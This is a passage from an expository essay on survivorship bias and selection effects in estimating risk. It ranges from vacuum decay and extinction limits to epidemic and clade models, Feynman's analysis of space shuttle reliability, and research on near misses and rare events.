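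For vacuum decay, L is the probability of no decay in 13.7 billion years, or e^(−13.7/τ) with τ in billions of years. L∗ is the probability that Earth would form as late as it did, given that observers evolved on it. L∗∗ is the joint probability of no decay so far, a planet forming at about 9.1 billion years, and observers appearing about 4.5 billion years later. If decay is independent of the other two events, their probabilities do not involve τ, so L∗∗ is again a constant times L.

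To see what L∗ leaves out, suppose that 80% of planets form 5 billion years after the Big Bang and 20% form at 9 billion years, and that observers always take another 4.5 billion years to evolve.

| Average time before destruction | Share of observers who live on late planets | Chance that a late planet survives until it has observers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No destruction | 20% | 1 |
| 4 billion years | 8.4% | 1 in 29 |
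| 2 billion years | 3.3% | 1 in 850 |
| 1 billion years | 0.5% | 1 in 730,000 |

For an observer on a late planet, the middle column makes an average time to destruction of 2 billion years six times less likely than no destruction. The last column, which also counts the planet's survival as evidence, makes it 850 times less likely. The middle column gives a smaller ratio because rescaling the distribution of formation dates removes the information about how few planets still had observers.

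With the real dates, L gives stricter limits than Tegmark and Bostrom found. L falls to 0.05 when τ is 13.7 billion years divided by the natural logarithm of 20, which Thomas gives as 4.5 billion years. The same formula gives the other limits.

| Confidence | Limit from Earth's late formation | Limit from survival |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 2.5 billion years | 4.5 billion years |
| 99% | 1.6 billion years | 2.9 billion years |
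| 99.9% | 1.1 billion years | 1.9 billion years |

### A rate shared by every planet

Counting survival therefore improves the limit by a factor of less than two. But Tegmark and Bostrom's method is easier to defend here than the anthropic shadow was in the Cold War, because every planet faces the same rate of vacuum decay, there may be an enormous number of planets, and nobody picked out Earth beforehand and predicted that it would last. In a very large universe, the self-sampling assumption gives roughly their answer and the self-indication assumption gives Thomas's. Someone who rejects Thomas's argument still has to accept that vacuum decay destroys a typical region less than about once in a billion years.

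Brewer and colleagues reach a similar view of what an observer's existence shows about life in general. If there are N observers and each has the same tiny chance of being Alice, the chance that she exists is proportional to N, and the chance of then picking her is proportional to 1/N. The two cancel, so her existence is not evidence that N is large. It does favour a high proportion of observers like her. For example, suppose she knows only that she was born in Wales and starts with no idea how the population of Wales compares with that of the United States. The probability that Wales has more people then rises from 1/2 to 3/4.

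The idea that life's survival is uninformative is still used. *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox* (Spahn and Teufl, 2026) models how likely we are to have received a signal from another civilisation. One input is the chance that primitive life on a planet dies out instead of evolving intelligence. Spahn and Teufl say that life's success on Earth does not support "any meaningful deductions" about this chance, but they then set it at 0.1, partly because life here has "proved rather resilient" through several global catastrophes.

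The two statements are hard to reconcile. For Earth alone, we can deduce a risk from the catastrophes. With a uniform prior on deadliness, surviving five mass extinctions puts the chance that the next one kills everything at 1 in 7. Spahn and Teufl need a figure for planets in general, though, and we could only be studying Earth's record if life here had survived. Their caution is therefore reasonable, but it should also apply to the resilience. They later let the chance vary anywhere between 0 and 1, which suits the evidence better than 0.1 does.

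### If danger helps to produce observers

Thomas's result assumes that when Earth formed and how long observers took to evolve do not depend on the rate of vacuum decay. This assumption is easy to accept because a bubble has no effect on a planet until it destroys it.

Extinction is less simple, because the disasters that kill species also shape how the survivors evolve. The asteroid that ended the dinosaurs, for example, probably helped mammals. Alexey Turchin and two anonymous co-authors propose that intelligence is most likely to appear in an unstable world. They argue that intelligence is a general adaptation, so it is most useful when the climate changes too quickly for specialised ones. If they are right, the factor in front of L does depend on μ.

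Only a very strong connection between extinction risk and the chance of observers appearing would overturn the limits. Suppose a species facing an annual risk of 1 in 14,000 is ten times as likely to become observers within 200,000 years as one facing a negligible risk. The odds against the high risk then fall from a million to one to 100,000 to one. The danger would cancel the evidence completely only if it made observers a million times as likely. Frequent disasters could instead delay the appearance of observers, which would strengthen the limits.

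The assumption of a constant rate may matter more for vacuum decay. *Surviving in a Metastable de Sitter Space-Time* (Kashyap, Mondal and colleagues, 2015) points out that a bubble can reach us from anywhere whose light could have reached us by now. That volume keeps growing, so our hazard rises even if bubbles form at a steady rate in each unit of space. The paper calculates that today's hazard is about 3.7 times the past average and will eventually reach about 56 times that average. Thomas's limit of 4.5 billion years applies to the past average. Dividing it by these ratios gives about 1.2 billion years for today's hazard and about 80 million for the distant future. This adjustment does not depend on observers, and it changes the limit more than the dispute about selection does.

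### A safe record in a fragile world

Turchin worries mainly that human activity could trigger a long-overdue natural catastrophe. Without such a trigger, the catastrophe might not happen for millions of years, just as an overinflated balloon can stay intact until somebody touches it with a pin.

To illustrate this, Turchin imagines a natural nuclear reactor in Earth's core that has an even chance of exploding in any 100 million years. Earth's chance of surviving 4.5 billion years is then 1 in 2⁴⁵, or about 1 in 35 trillion. People alive now would still have little to fear from a spontaneous explosion. But a probe sent down to the core might set one off, and they could not have learned of that danger from Earth's history.

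Turchin's real concern is the climate. Earth has been about 15°C warmer than it is now without tipping into a *moist greenhouse*, a hot, humid state about 45°C warmer than today that would probably kill everyone. Turchin says that the anthropic shadow makes it unreliable to infer from this that the tipping point lies between 15 and 45°C above today's temperature. To allow for the possibility that Earth was lucky, Turchin divides the range by ten and suggests that the tipping point could be only 1.5 to 4.5°C away.

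A commenter asked where the factor of ten came from and reconstructed it using an exponential distribution like the ones above. If Earth once warmed by 18°C and had a chance p of surviving, the average further warming before disaster is 18/ln(1/p), which is 2.6°C if p is 0.1% and 26°C if p is 50%. Turchin replied that 0.1% seemed a reasonable estimate. The alarming answer depends almost entirely on that choice. The commenter also noticed that a climate model Turchin relied on started from a planet 6°C warmer than today's Earth. Turchin then put the tipping point at around 9 or 10°C.

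Turchin considers the objection that survivors are more likely to live on safe planets, and replies that safe planets may be very rare. If 10,000 planets each have a 1% chance of surviving and only 10 are perfectly safe, about 100 dangerous planets will survive along with the 10 safe ones. This is correct, and it is ordinary Bayesian reasoning with a prior of 1,000 to 1 in favour of danger. For the reactor in the core, the prior would have to favour danger by more than 35 trillion to one for danger to remain the likelier explanation. Turchin also suggests that every habitable planet might share some minimum level of risk, so that none are safe. That is possible, but the evidence for it has to come from geology or climate science, because the record of survival is evidence against it wherever a safer alternative exists.

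The worry that Earth is fragile doesn't depend on a selection effect. A fragile planet could be stable under natural conditions but become unstable if its inhabitants warmed it by 4°C within a century. Both this planet and a sturdy one were certain to last 4.5 billion years, so Earth's long record doesn't change the odds of which kind it is, as in Popper's objection to induction. Even Thomas's Martian, Jill, knows no more than we do about how Earth will respond to something new.

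Most of Turchin's best points are about differences between present risks and the past events used to judge them. Human emissions are warming the planet unusually fast, the Sun is brighter than it was during past warm periods, and more methane may now lie frozen under the sea. Turchin also cites the physicist Adrian Kent's observation that cosmic rays are an imperfect guide to the safety of colliders. Whatever a cosmic ray produces keeps moving at nearly the speed of light, whereas the products of a collider's beams can be almost at rest relative to the Earth, which would give a tiny black hole more time to grow.

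ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, quote the limit of 1 in 870,000 a year and a similar caution from the risk researcher Seth Baum that early humans lacked modern civilisation's fragile systems. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues themselves give the example of a country that might mistake a small asteroid impact for a nuclear attack and retaliate. They suggest using the natural limits as a baseline. Anyone who thinks natural diseases now carry a 1 in 1,000 annual risk of extinction has to explain how modern conditions made them at least 14 times as dangerous as before, or 870 times if we use the record of the whole genus.

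## Epidemics and lineages studied because they survived

The people in Thomas's argument study a danger that they or their ancestors survived. Many researchers instead study survivors from outside, choosing them after the danger has passed. Epidemiologists mostly have data on outbreaks that grew large enough to notice, and biologists know most about groups of animals that still exist. Ordinary methods can give these researchers badly wrong answers, so they should correct for survival.

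### Outbreaks that did not fizzle out

The *basic reproduction number*, R₀, is the average number of people that one infected person infects when everyone else is susceptible. An outbreak can grow if R₀ is above 1, but it often dies out anyway, because the first few people infected may happen to recover before they infect anyone. An outbreak that starts with i cases dies out with probability (1/R₀)ⁱ. If R₀ is 1.5, one that starts with a single case dies out two times in three.

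Ali, Overton and colleagues (2023), in *Deterministic epidemic models overestimate the basic reproduction number of observed outbreaks*, simulated a million outbreaks that took off, all with an R₀ of 1.5, and fitted standard models to them. The estimates of R₀ tended to be too high. These models assume that an outbreak grows steadily at the average rate across all outbreaks, including those that die out, but the data came only from outbreaks that took off.

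If the unit of time is the average length of an infection, the average number of current cases after ten units is e⁵, or about 148, counting extinct outbreaks as zero. Only 33.5% of outbreaks are still going by then, so those have an average of e⁵/0.335, or about 443 cases. Someone who assumes steady growth from one case to 443 will estimate R₀ at about 1.61, when the true value is 1.5. The estimate is 1.71 after five units and 1.55 after twenty, because a lucky start matters less as the record gets longer.

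To remove the bias, Ali and colleagues added a term to the growth equation for the chance that a surviving outbreak has only one case left. The new estimates centred on 1.5. They also note that the bias disappears if the fit starts when many people are already infected, since the outbreak is then very unlikely to die out.

### A likelihood for survivors

A *birth-death model* describes a number that goes up or down by one at random and stays at zero if it gets there. In an epidemic, each new infection is a birth and each recovery is a death. *Likelihood-based inference for birth-death processes with composite birth mechanisms* (Lalovic, Georgiou and Kiss, 2026) uses a model in which people can catch a disease either from one infected person or from the joint influence of two. The observer sees only how many people are infected at each moment and has to estimate the rate of each kind of transmission.

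Lalovic and colleagues simulated a population of 100 people, 10 of them infected at the start. The true transmission rates, scaled for population size, were 1.01 and 3.70, and an infection lasted one unit of time on average. With these settings, an outbreak has about an even chance of reaching 45 cases, the level at which infections and recoveries balance, and fewer than 1 in 100 outbreaks last 1,000 units. The researchers estimated the rates from 200 outbreaks that did last that long, using the ordinary likelihood. The estimates were biased, and neither longer records nor data on which kind of transmission caused each infection removed the bias.

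The reason is clearest when only one person is infected. That person may recover before infecting anyone, which ends the outbreak. But in a record chosen because the outbreak survived, the next event is always a new infection. The ordinary likelihood counts this as evidence that the disease spreads easily, even though it results only from how the researcher chose the record.

The remedy is a *survival-conditioned likelihood*. If θ stands for the unknown rates and T for the length of the record, it is

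P(record | θ) / P(survival until T | θ)

Dividing by the chance of survival keeps a set of rates from losing support because it makes survival improbable. Its support then depends on how well it predicts the details of the record among outbreaks that survived.

This exact form is awkward to use because an outbreak that has to last until time T behaves differently as T approaches. Lalovic and colleagues replace it with an approximation that is close when records are long. Let g(k) measure the prospects of long survival with k people infected. They multiply the infection rate by g(k + 1)/g(k) and the recovery rate by g(k − 1)/g(k). This makes infections more frequent and recoveries less frequent, mostly when few people are infected. Since g(0) is zero, nobody recovers while only one person is infected. With these altered rates, the average estimates approached the true values as the records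 got longer.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues did something similar when they assumed that humans had become observers. In our simplest case, the correction would leave the agent with no evidence about its hazard, even after a million safe days. Its whole record is that it survived, so the probability of the record equals the probability of survival, and dividing one by the other gives 1 for every hazard.

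### The push of the past

Biologists use the same models for species. A birth is one species splitting into two, a death is an extinction, and a *clade* is an ancestral species with all its descendants. Surviving clades often seem to have diversified very fast at first and then slowed down. Some of this slowdown would appear even if the rates of splitting and extinction never changed, because clades that happened to start slowly were more likely to die out. Biologists call this the *push of the past*. People have also explained the pattern by empty ecological niches, or by early animals having more flexible development.

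Budd and Mann (2018), in *History is written by the victors*, calculated its size. Let λ be the rate at which a species splits, and let s be the chance that a single species has descendants alive today. In a short time Δt, a new clade splits with probability λΔt. It then has two species, and the chance that at least one leaves living descendants is 1 − (1 − s)², or s(2 − s). That is 2 − s times the chance for a single species. By Bayes' rule, the initial rate of splitting among surviving clades is therefore

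(2 − s)λ

For an old clade, s is usually small, so survivors start out splitting at about twice the normal rate. Their observed extinction rate starts at zero, because if the only species had died, there would be no clade to study.

In Budd and Mann's main example, each species splits at a rate of 0.5107 per million years and dies out at a rate of 0.5. The number of species therefore grows by about 0.0107 per species per million years on average. Clades that survive for 500 million years at first grow by about 1 per species per million years, nearly 100 times as fast. Only 2.1% of clades last that long, and half die out within 2 million years.

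At the average rate, one species would grow to about 210 in 500 million years. Dividing 210 by the 2.1% chance of survival gives 10,000, the size of the surviving clade in the example, just as dividing 148 by 0.335 gave the size of a surviving outbreak. A biologist who assumed steady growth from one species to 10,000 would estimate a growth rate of 0.0184, which is 72% too high.

A high extinction rate makes the push larger, which makes the survivors' early history look more successful. Budd and Mann think the push could explain much of the rapid diversification of birds after the dinosaurs went extinct. They don't rule out biological explanations, but they argue that an early burst in a surviving clade is not enough to establish one. A burst in a clade that soon died out would be better evidence.

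Biologists also like to study large clades, which adds a separate bias. Budd and Mann (2020), in *Survival and selection biases in early animal evolution*, point out that a clade can survive with one living species or with thousands. Those with thousands are more likely to have diversified quickly early on by chance, so correcting only for survival does not remove this bias.

### What happens to estimated extinction rates

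Leaving out dead clades tends to make extinction look rarer than it was. *The time-dependent reconstructed evolutionary process with a key-role for mass-extinction events* (2013) notes that the estimated extinction rate is higher when the likelihood is conditioned on survival. But leaving out other clades can make extinction look more common than it was.

Beaulieu and O'Meara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Bias in Birth-Death Models*, simulated 100,000 evolutionary trees with a speciation rate of 0.1 and an extinction rate of 0.05. Their method already corrected for survival, but like many researchers, they discarded clades with only two living species because a common formula cannot handle them. They compared estimates made with and without a correction for those missing clades.

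| Age of clades in millions of years | Speciation, uncorrected | Speciation, corrected | Extinction, uncorrected | Extinction, corrected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0.165 | 0.093 | 0.096 | 0.055 |
| 10 | 0.121 | 0.095 | 0.071 | 0.056 |
| 20 | 0.104 | 0.098 | 0.061 | 0.058 |
| 30 | 0.101 | 0.099 | 0.060 | 0.059 |

In the youngest clades, the uncorrected estimate of the extinction rate is nearly double the true rate. Many young clades have had little time to grow beyond two species, so discarding those that haven't leaves the ones that grew unusually fast. The effect almost disappears after 30 million years. A correction therefore has to match how researchers chose their cases, and correcting for survival alone may not be enough.

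Even the right likelihood cannot supply information that is missing from data on survivors. Do Rosario Petrucci, May and Heath (2025), in *Fossils improve extinction-rate estimates under state-dependent diversification models*, simulated clades with 100 living species and extinction rates of at least 0.03. Estimates from the living species alone clustered near zero. Adding fossils, including those of extinct species, made the estimates more accurate. They attributed the low estimates to how little information living species provide about extinction, so adding data on some of those that died may help more than improving the formula.

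### When to correct for survival

An individual's survival is ordinary evidence if the individual would have been in the sample whatever happened to it, with its death recorded if it died. If somebody chose it after seeing that it had survived, the likelihood should be conditioned on survival. Lalovic and colleagues similarly say that the ordinary likelihood is appropriate only if the record is a typical result of the whole process, including the runs that die out.

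A single clade picked because it is still alive is as much a selected case as each of a hundred, so conditioning on survival can be justified even when researchers study only one. Lalovic and colleagues condition on survival when they analyse a single outbreak, and they are right to do so if it came to their attention because it lasted. The 2013 paper on evolutionary trees, in contrast, suggests that conditioning on survival is justified only when researchers combine many trees, and that it may be better not to do so for a single one.

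Suppose a new sport kills either 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10 participants per outing. Both rates are equally probable beforehand, and everyone faces the same risk. Anna has survived 50 outings. The chance of that is 95% at the lower risk and 0.5% at the higher one, so her record favours the lower risk by about 185 to 1. If she had died, she couldn't have recorded it, but anyone following her from the start could have, and nobody would have replaced her with a survivor. Her record passes the test, as do those of the people in Thomas's example who were picked when young and reached 100.

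Suppose 10,000 people have each attempted 50 outings, and a newspaper profiles one who survived them all. About 9,500 people would survive at the lower risk and about 50 at the higher one. The newspaper could have found a survivor either way, so a reader learns almost nothing about the risk from the profile. If only 100 people had attempted the outings, the profile would favour the lower risk by about 2.5 to 1, because at the higher risk there would probably have been no survivors. The reader would learn far more by finding out how many of the others are still alive.

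Anna should stop disagreeing with the reader of her profile once the newspaper calls her, because being picked is evidence that there are few other survivors. If the newspaper picks one survivor at random, her chance of being picked is about 1 in 9,500 at the lower risk and 1 in 50 at the higher one. The call therefore favours the higher risk by about 185 to 1, which cancels the evidence from her own record.

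All this assumes that everyone faces the same risk. If some people are more careful than others, a reader can still conclude that the person in the profile is probably careful, even though the newspaper chose a survivor. Similarly, a random survivor in the deadly coin example probably has a safe coin.

Fossils provide a real case in which individuals differ and the data include deaths. *Survivorship Bias Explains Age-Dependent Extinction in Fossil Genera* (Tikhonov, Sneppen and colleagues, 2026) used a database of the first and last known appearance of each genus (a group of closely related species) of marine animals. Older genera were more likely than younger ones to survive an extinction event, and some biologists think that genera become less vulnerable to extinction as they age.

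Tikhonov and colleagues tried a simpler explanation. In their model, each genus has a fixed toughness, and each extinction event kills as many genera as the database records, starting with those whose toughness, adjusted for luck, is lowest. The amount of luck was the only fitted parameter, and the model's survival rates had a correlation of 0.95 with the real ones. Letting toughness change with age barely improved the fit. A genus that has survived several extinctions is therefore probably tough, but there is no sign that genera in general became tougher with age. Tikhonov and colleagues estimate a genus's toughness by applying Bayes' rule to its past survivals in the ordinary way.

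Even this database omits some extinct genera, because it includes only genera that left fossils. Budd and Mann point out that just after a mass extinction, new groups have so few species that many die out before leaving any fossils.

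## Space shuttle flights and human responses to near misses

People who run a new machine have to judge its dangers from a few dozen trials. By January 1986, NASA had flown 24 space shuttle missions without losing a shuttle. On the 25th, Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard.

In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Rogers Commission's report to the president on the accident, the physicist Richard Feynman wrote that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on any one flight ranged from about 1 in 100, among working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, among managers. At 1 in 100,000, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

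The 24 safe flights were weak evidence for settling this disagreement. The chance of 24 safe flights was 99.98% on the managers' figure and 78.6% on the engineers' figure, so the record favoured the managers by only about 1.27 to 1. Someone who had started out thinking the two figures equally likely should still have given the engineers' figure a 44% chance before the 25th launch. The accident was a thousand times as likely on the engineers' figure, so it shifted the odds to about 790 to 1 in their favour. By the time the programme ended in 2011, NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

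### The rule of three

A clean record does put some limit on the risk. If p is the chance of a loss per flight, the highest p that still gives n safe flights in a row a 5% chance, the conventional cut-off, is the solution of

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

which is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. This is the *rule of three*: if an event has not happened in n trials, its rate could still be as high as about 3/n.

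| Safe flights in a row | How strongly they favour 1 in 100,000 over 1 in 100 | Highest risk under the rule of three |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 24 | 1.27 to 1 | 1 in 8 |
| 100 | 2.7 to 1 | 1 in 33 |
| 300 | 20 to 1 | 1 in 100 |
| 1,000 | 23,000 to 1 | 1 in 333 |

A few hundred safe flights would have been enough to rule out the engineers' figure, but not to establish the managers' figure. Even 1,000 safe flights would be unsurprising if the risk were 1 in 1,000. NASA would have needed about 300,000 safe flights to bring the upper limit on the risk down to the managers' 1 in 100,000.

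Feynman gave a looser version of the rule, in which a string of perfect flights shows that the risk is probably less than one in the number of flights so far. (At a risk of exactly 1 in n, there is still about a 37% chance of n safe flights.)

The managers' figure therefore can't have come from the shuttle's own record, and the records of other rockets suggested a higher risk. Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought that 1 in 50 was fairer for mature designs, that special care might bring it below 1 in 100, and that 1 in 1,000 was probably unattainable. The shuttle had two such rockets, which doubled the risk. NASA officials replied that those rockets had carried no crew, and that a crewed vehicle's chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". They also cited their history of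 successful missions. Feynman pointed out that they were relying on this historical record while rejecting the one that included failures.

### Seals that were not supposed to erode

The shuttle had also had near misses, which a count of losses leaves out. Hot gas had eroded the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of the booster rockets, and on some flights it had blown past them. NASA's reviewers accepted the damage because earlier flights with similar damage had come back safely. Feynman compared this to Russian roulette, in which surviving the first shot "is little comfort for the next". His point roughly holds for the two estimates above, because one safe flight favours the lower estimate by a ratio of only 1.01 to 1.

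Like a nuclear close call, an eroded seal that held was evidence both that erosion was common and that it was not always fatal. Suppose that seals had eroded on 6 of the 24 flights. With uniform priors on both probabilities, the chance of erosion on the next flight is 7/26 and the chance that erosion, if it occurs, destroys the shuttle is 1/8, so the risk of losing the shuttle to erosion is 3.4%. If no seal had ever eroded, the same method would give 1/26 × 1/2, or 1.9%. The exact figures depend on the priors, but in this example the near misses should have raised the estimated risk. Officials instead treated each safe return as a reason to worry less about erosion, without asking why it was happening.

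Officials also assumed that the next erosion would be like the earlier ones. On one flight, gas had eroded a third of a ring's radius. Tests had shown that a ring failed only when cut a full radius deep, so officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman answered that if a new bridge develops a crack a third of the way through a beam, it has no safety factor, because the designers did not expect it to crack. No one understood why the damage varied so much, either. NASA's formula for predicting erosion fitted the data so loosely that the actual erosion could plausibly have been twice the prediction. Challenger then took off on a colder morning than any earlier shuttle.

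NASA had better evidence about the shuttle's main engines, because an engine can fail on a test stand without killing anyone. The engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, with 13 of those failures in the first half. Feynman guessed that there would be at least one more surprise in the next 250,000 seconds, a chance of 1 in 500 per engine per flight.

But changing the definition of failure could hide some of this evidence. The American aviation regulator counted a cracked turbine blade as a failure, and many of the shuttle's blades had cracked. NASA counted only a complete fracture as a failure, so it could say that no engine had yet failed in this way.

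### Do people learn the wrong lesson from near misses?

Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley, who study decisions in organisations, tested whether other people make the same mistake. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), they argued that organisations learn from obvious failures but treat near misses as successes. In one of their experiments, all participants saw data on past failures, but only some also read a paragraph about near misses. Those who read it were more willing to take the risk.

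Whether this was a mistake depends on how well people knew the risk beforehand. Suppose forecasters have followed 1,000 storms like the one approaching a town, and 300 of them hit. If this storm turns away, Laplace's method lowers the estimate for the next one from 30.04% to 30.01%. A family that knows this record and now feels much safer is making an error by Bayes' rule. But a family with no data on past storms and a uniform prior should lower its estimate from 1/2 to 1/3. The participants with the extra paragraph were closer to the first family, because they also had the failure data. The more data they had, the less the near misses should have affected them.

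Later studies focused mainly on hurricanes. Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011), in *Why Near‐Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*, proposed that news of earlier near misses lowers people's sense of the risk, and therefore their willingness to prepare. According to Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security*, the effect appeared among professional risk experts as well as the general public.

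In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) found that people took more risks when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not happen, and fewer when they saw it as one that almost did. On the disaster-prevention site PreventionWeb, Dillon calls the first kind resilient near misses and the second kind vulnerable near misses. One of Dillon's examples is a house that survives a mudslide because of the way some trees happened to be growing.

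Both readings can be correct. If the trees are still standing and would stop the next mudslide too, the owner has reason to feel safer. If the mud swept them away, the owner has learned that mudslides reach the house and that nothing now protects it. So neither reading follows from Bayes' rule in general. The owner has to find out what stopped the mud and whether it will be there next time, which NASA never did for its seals.

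The evidence from real storms is weaker than the evidence from experiments. A field study of Hurricanes Bertha and Fran, which PreventionWeb also describes, found no "cry wolf" effect; that is, a warning about a storm that did little harm did not make people ignore the next warning. De Wolf, Robinson and colleagues (2024) point out in *Factors of influence on flood risk perceptions related to Hurricane Dorian* that earlier near-miss research used hypothetical scenarios. They were able to study a real case in 2019, when Dorian turned away from Florida after forecasters had expected it to strike.

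Interviewers telephoned 871 people in flood-prone areas during the five days when Hurricane Dorian threatened them, and surveyed 255 of them again several months later. The surveys measured worry about flooding, concern about its consequences, the perceived yearly chance of a flood and the expected cost of repairs. All four fell, but only the drop in worry, from 2.6 to 2.4, was statistically significant. If the four measures were independent, at least one result that strong would occur by chance about 7% of the time.

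The comparison would be flawed even with a larger sample, because the first survey took place while a hurricane was approaching, when anyone would be more worried than usual. Worry may have fallen afterwards just because the emergency was over. To show that the near miss made people complacent, de Wolf and colleagues would need to know how worried respondents had been before the storm threatened. Respondents' estimates of the yearly chance of a flood did not change significantly, and by Bayes' rule they had little reason to, since one storm's change of course is only weak evidence of how often a house floods.

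### Rare events that small samples miss

People can underestimate a danger even when nothing stops them from seeing it. For *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Hertwig, Barron and colleagues gave 100 students at the Technion in Israel choices between pairs of lotteries. Half the students read a description of each lottery. The others saw two unlabelled buttons and could click each as often as they liked to see sample outcomes before choosing one lottery to play for real money. Each student faced three of the six pairs.

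In one problem, students chose between a certain loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32. The gamble is slightly worse on average, with an expected loss of 3.2 points. Among students who read the odds, 36% took the gamble, compared with 72% of those who learned by clicking. When the choice was between a certain gain of 3 points and a 10% chance of gaining 32, 48% of the readers gambled, compared with 20% of the clickers. In both problems, the clickers chose as if the rare outcome mattered less, so a taste for risk alone doesn't explain their choices. The gap between the groups averaged 36 percentage points over the six problems.

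The main reason is that the clickers stopped early. They drew a median of 15 samples per problem, or about seven from each button. An outcome with a 10% chance fails to appear in seven draws 48% of the time. Across the problems, 78% of the clickers saw the rare outcome less often than its probability predicted. In the problem with the rare loss, all 12 students who saw the loss less often than expected took the gamble, compared with 6 of the other 13.

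Even if everyone took 20 samples, more people would see a rare event too seldom than too often. Hertwig and colleagues calculate that if 1,000 people each draw 20 times from a lottery in which one outcome has a 10% chance, 392 will see that outcome less than twice, 285 exactly twice and 323 more than twice. The average is still two because some people see it many more times. Underestimates are therefore more common, but overestimates can be larger. In the deadly coin game, by contrast, a few survivors badly underestimated their risk while the rest slightly overestimated theirs.

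In *“Decisions from experience” = sampling error + prospect theory*, Fox and Hadar (2006) reanalysed the data and repeated the experiment with 46 students, whom they also asked to estimate the probabilities. The students' estimates closely matched the frequencies in their own samples, with a median correlation of 0.97 and a typical error of 6 percentage points. When Fox and Hadar used the frequencies that students had seen, most choices fitted the standard theory of how people respond to written odds. They concluded that the original result was almost entirely due to sampling error.

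The students reported their samples accurately, but a sample frequency is not always a good estimate. Someone who draws seven times and never sees a loss has observed a loss frequency of zero. With a uniform prior, the rule of succession puts the chance of a loss at 1/9, slightly above the true 1/10. The students can hardly be blamed for missing this, because they did not know that a loss of 32 was possible, whereas an agent worried about its own death knows that death is the outcome missing from its record.

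Later research found a smaller gap. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) collected 80 data sets in which 4,400 people made 45,239 decisions from experience. In the 33 data sets that allowed a direct comparison, the gap averaged 9.7 percentage points and went in the expected direction in 21. It was about 20 points when one option was certain and almost disappeared when both were risky. People who could sample freely failed to see at least one possible outcome in 36% of trials.

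Researchers still disagree about whether any gap between description and experience remains once sampling error is removed. Wulff and colleagues found that some of it did. But in *The reversed description-experience gap*, Glöckner, Hilbig and colleagues reported two reanalyses and three new experiments in which people gave rare events more weight after experience than after description. *The Experience-Experience Gap* suggests that the gap depends on whether the task lets people learn the full range of outcomes. It compared two ways of learning from experience, and people's preferences differed between them in much the same way as between description and experience. None of these findings affects the simplest cause of the gap, which is that someone who takes a small sample will probably miss a rare event.

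Doctors and their patients face this problem too. Hertwig and Wulff (2021), in *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk*, consider seizures caused by fever after the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine, which affect 2 to 16 in every 10,000 children. At the lower rate, a doctor would have to give 3,466 injections to have an even chance of seeing one. A doctor who has given 1,000 without a seizure may feel that the published risk is exaggerated. But by the rule of three, that record is compatible with a rate of up to 30 in 10,000, so it gives no good reason to doubt even the highest published figure.

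Hertwig and Wulff also use the rule of succession to explain why nearly 800,000 people live in the danger zone around Vesuvius, which last erupted in 1944. A resident who has seen 20 years without an eruption can reasonably be more than 99.9% sure that there won't be one tomorrow. But by the same rule, the chance of another 20 quiet years is only about 1/2. Someone deciding whether to raise a family there needs the second figure, as well as a volcanologist's advice.

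### The hot stove effect

Experience can also make a danger look worse than it is. A cat that burns itself on a hot stove may never sit on a stove again, even a cold one, so it never learns that most stoves are safe. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the *hot stove effect* and used it to explain why people and organisations seem averse to risk and change. A learner that avoids whatever has gone badly will correct an overly favourable impression by trying the thing again, but it won't correct an overly harsh one.

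Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, showed that the effect doesn't require complete avoidance. In the main example, the true average payoff is zero. A learner takes two samples, then ten more if their average is positive but only one more if it is negative. If the first two samples average +1, the expected overall average after ten more is 2/12, or 1/6. If they average −1, the expected overall average after one more is −2/3. Good and bad starts are equally common, but a bad start affects the final estimate more because fewer samples follow it. With payoffs that have a standard deviation of 1, the final estimate averages −0.141, and 58.7% of learners end up with an estimate below zero.

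The same thing happens with a danger that injures without killing. Suppose that an activity has a chance p of injuring someone on each outing, and that people give it up after their first injury. Someone who quits after T outings has a raw injury rate of 1/T. The average of this over everyone who quits is

(p / (1 − p)) × ln(1/p)

If the true risk is 1 in 10, the average estimate is about 26%, and 61% of people overestimate the risk. If that were the risk of death, everyone still alive would have a raw rate of zero. The two errors go in opposite directions because an injured person's record ends just after an accident, while a living person's record ends before the first fatal one.

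A Bayesian can correct for this without knowing why the record ended. After one injury in T outings, a uniform prior gives an estimated risk of 2/(T + 2), whether the person stopped because of the injury or had always planned to go T times. Denrell proved that Bayesian estimates are right on average, over all the cases the prior allows, however the learner decides how much to sample. But when payoffs and the prior both follow normal distributions, more than half of Bayesian learners who sample more after good results end up with an estimate below the prior average, while a minority end up with much higher estimates that balance these out.

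Giving up after an injury can therefore be a sensible choice based on a sensible belief. For example, it isn't worth burning yourself several more times to find out exactly how often stoves are hot. But it is a mistake to treat the injury rate you had experienced when you quit as the true rate, or to avoid learning more even when you can do so safely, such as by asking people who carried on.

The effect of a bad experience can also fade faster than the evidence justifies. Hertwig and Wulff describe a study of young drivers who braked and turned less sharply for at least two months after a severe crash. In the third month, their risky driving increased again, though not to its earlier level. If a driver has had one crash in 1,000 days, 60 more days without one should lower the estimated daily risk by only about 6%, so much of the rebound was probably due to forgetting. Another study they cite,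 of 1,300 settlements, found that people moved to safer ground after a major flood, but the second generation moved back towards the river. The second generation's own dry years were real evidence that floods are rare, so they were wrong only if they left out the flood their parents remembered.

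## A game of chance in which losing ends the learning

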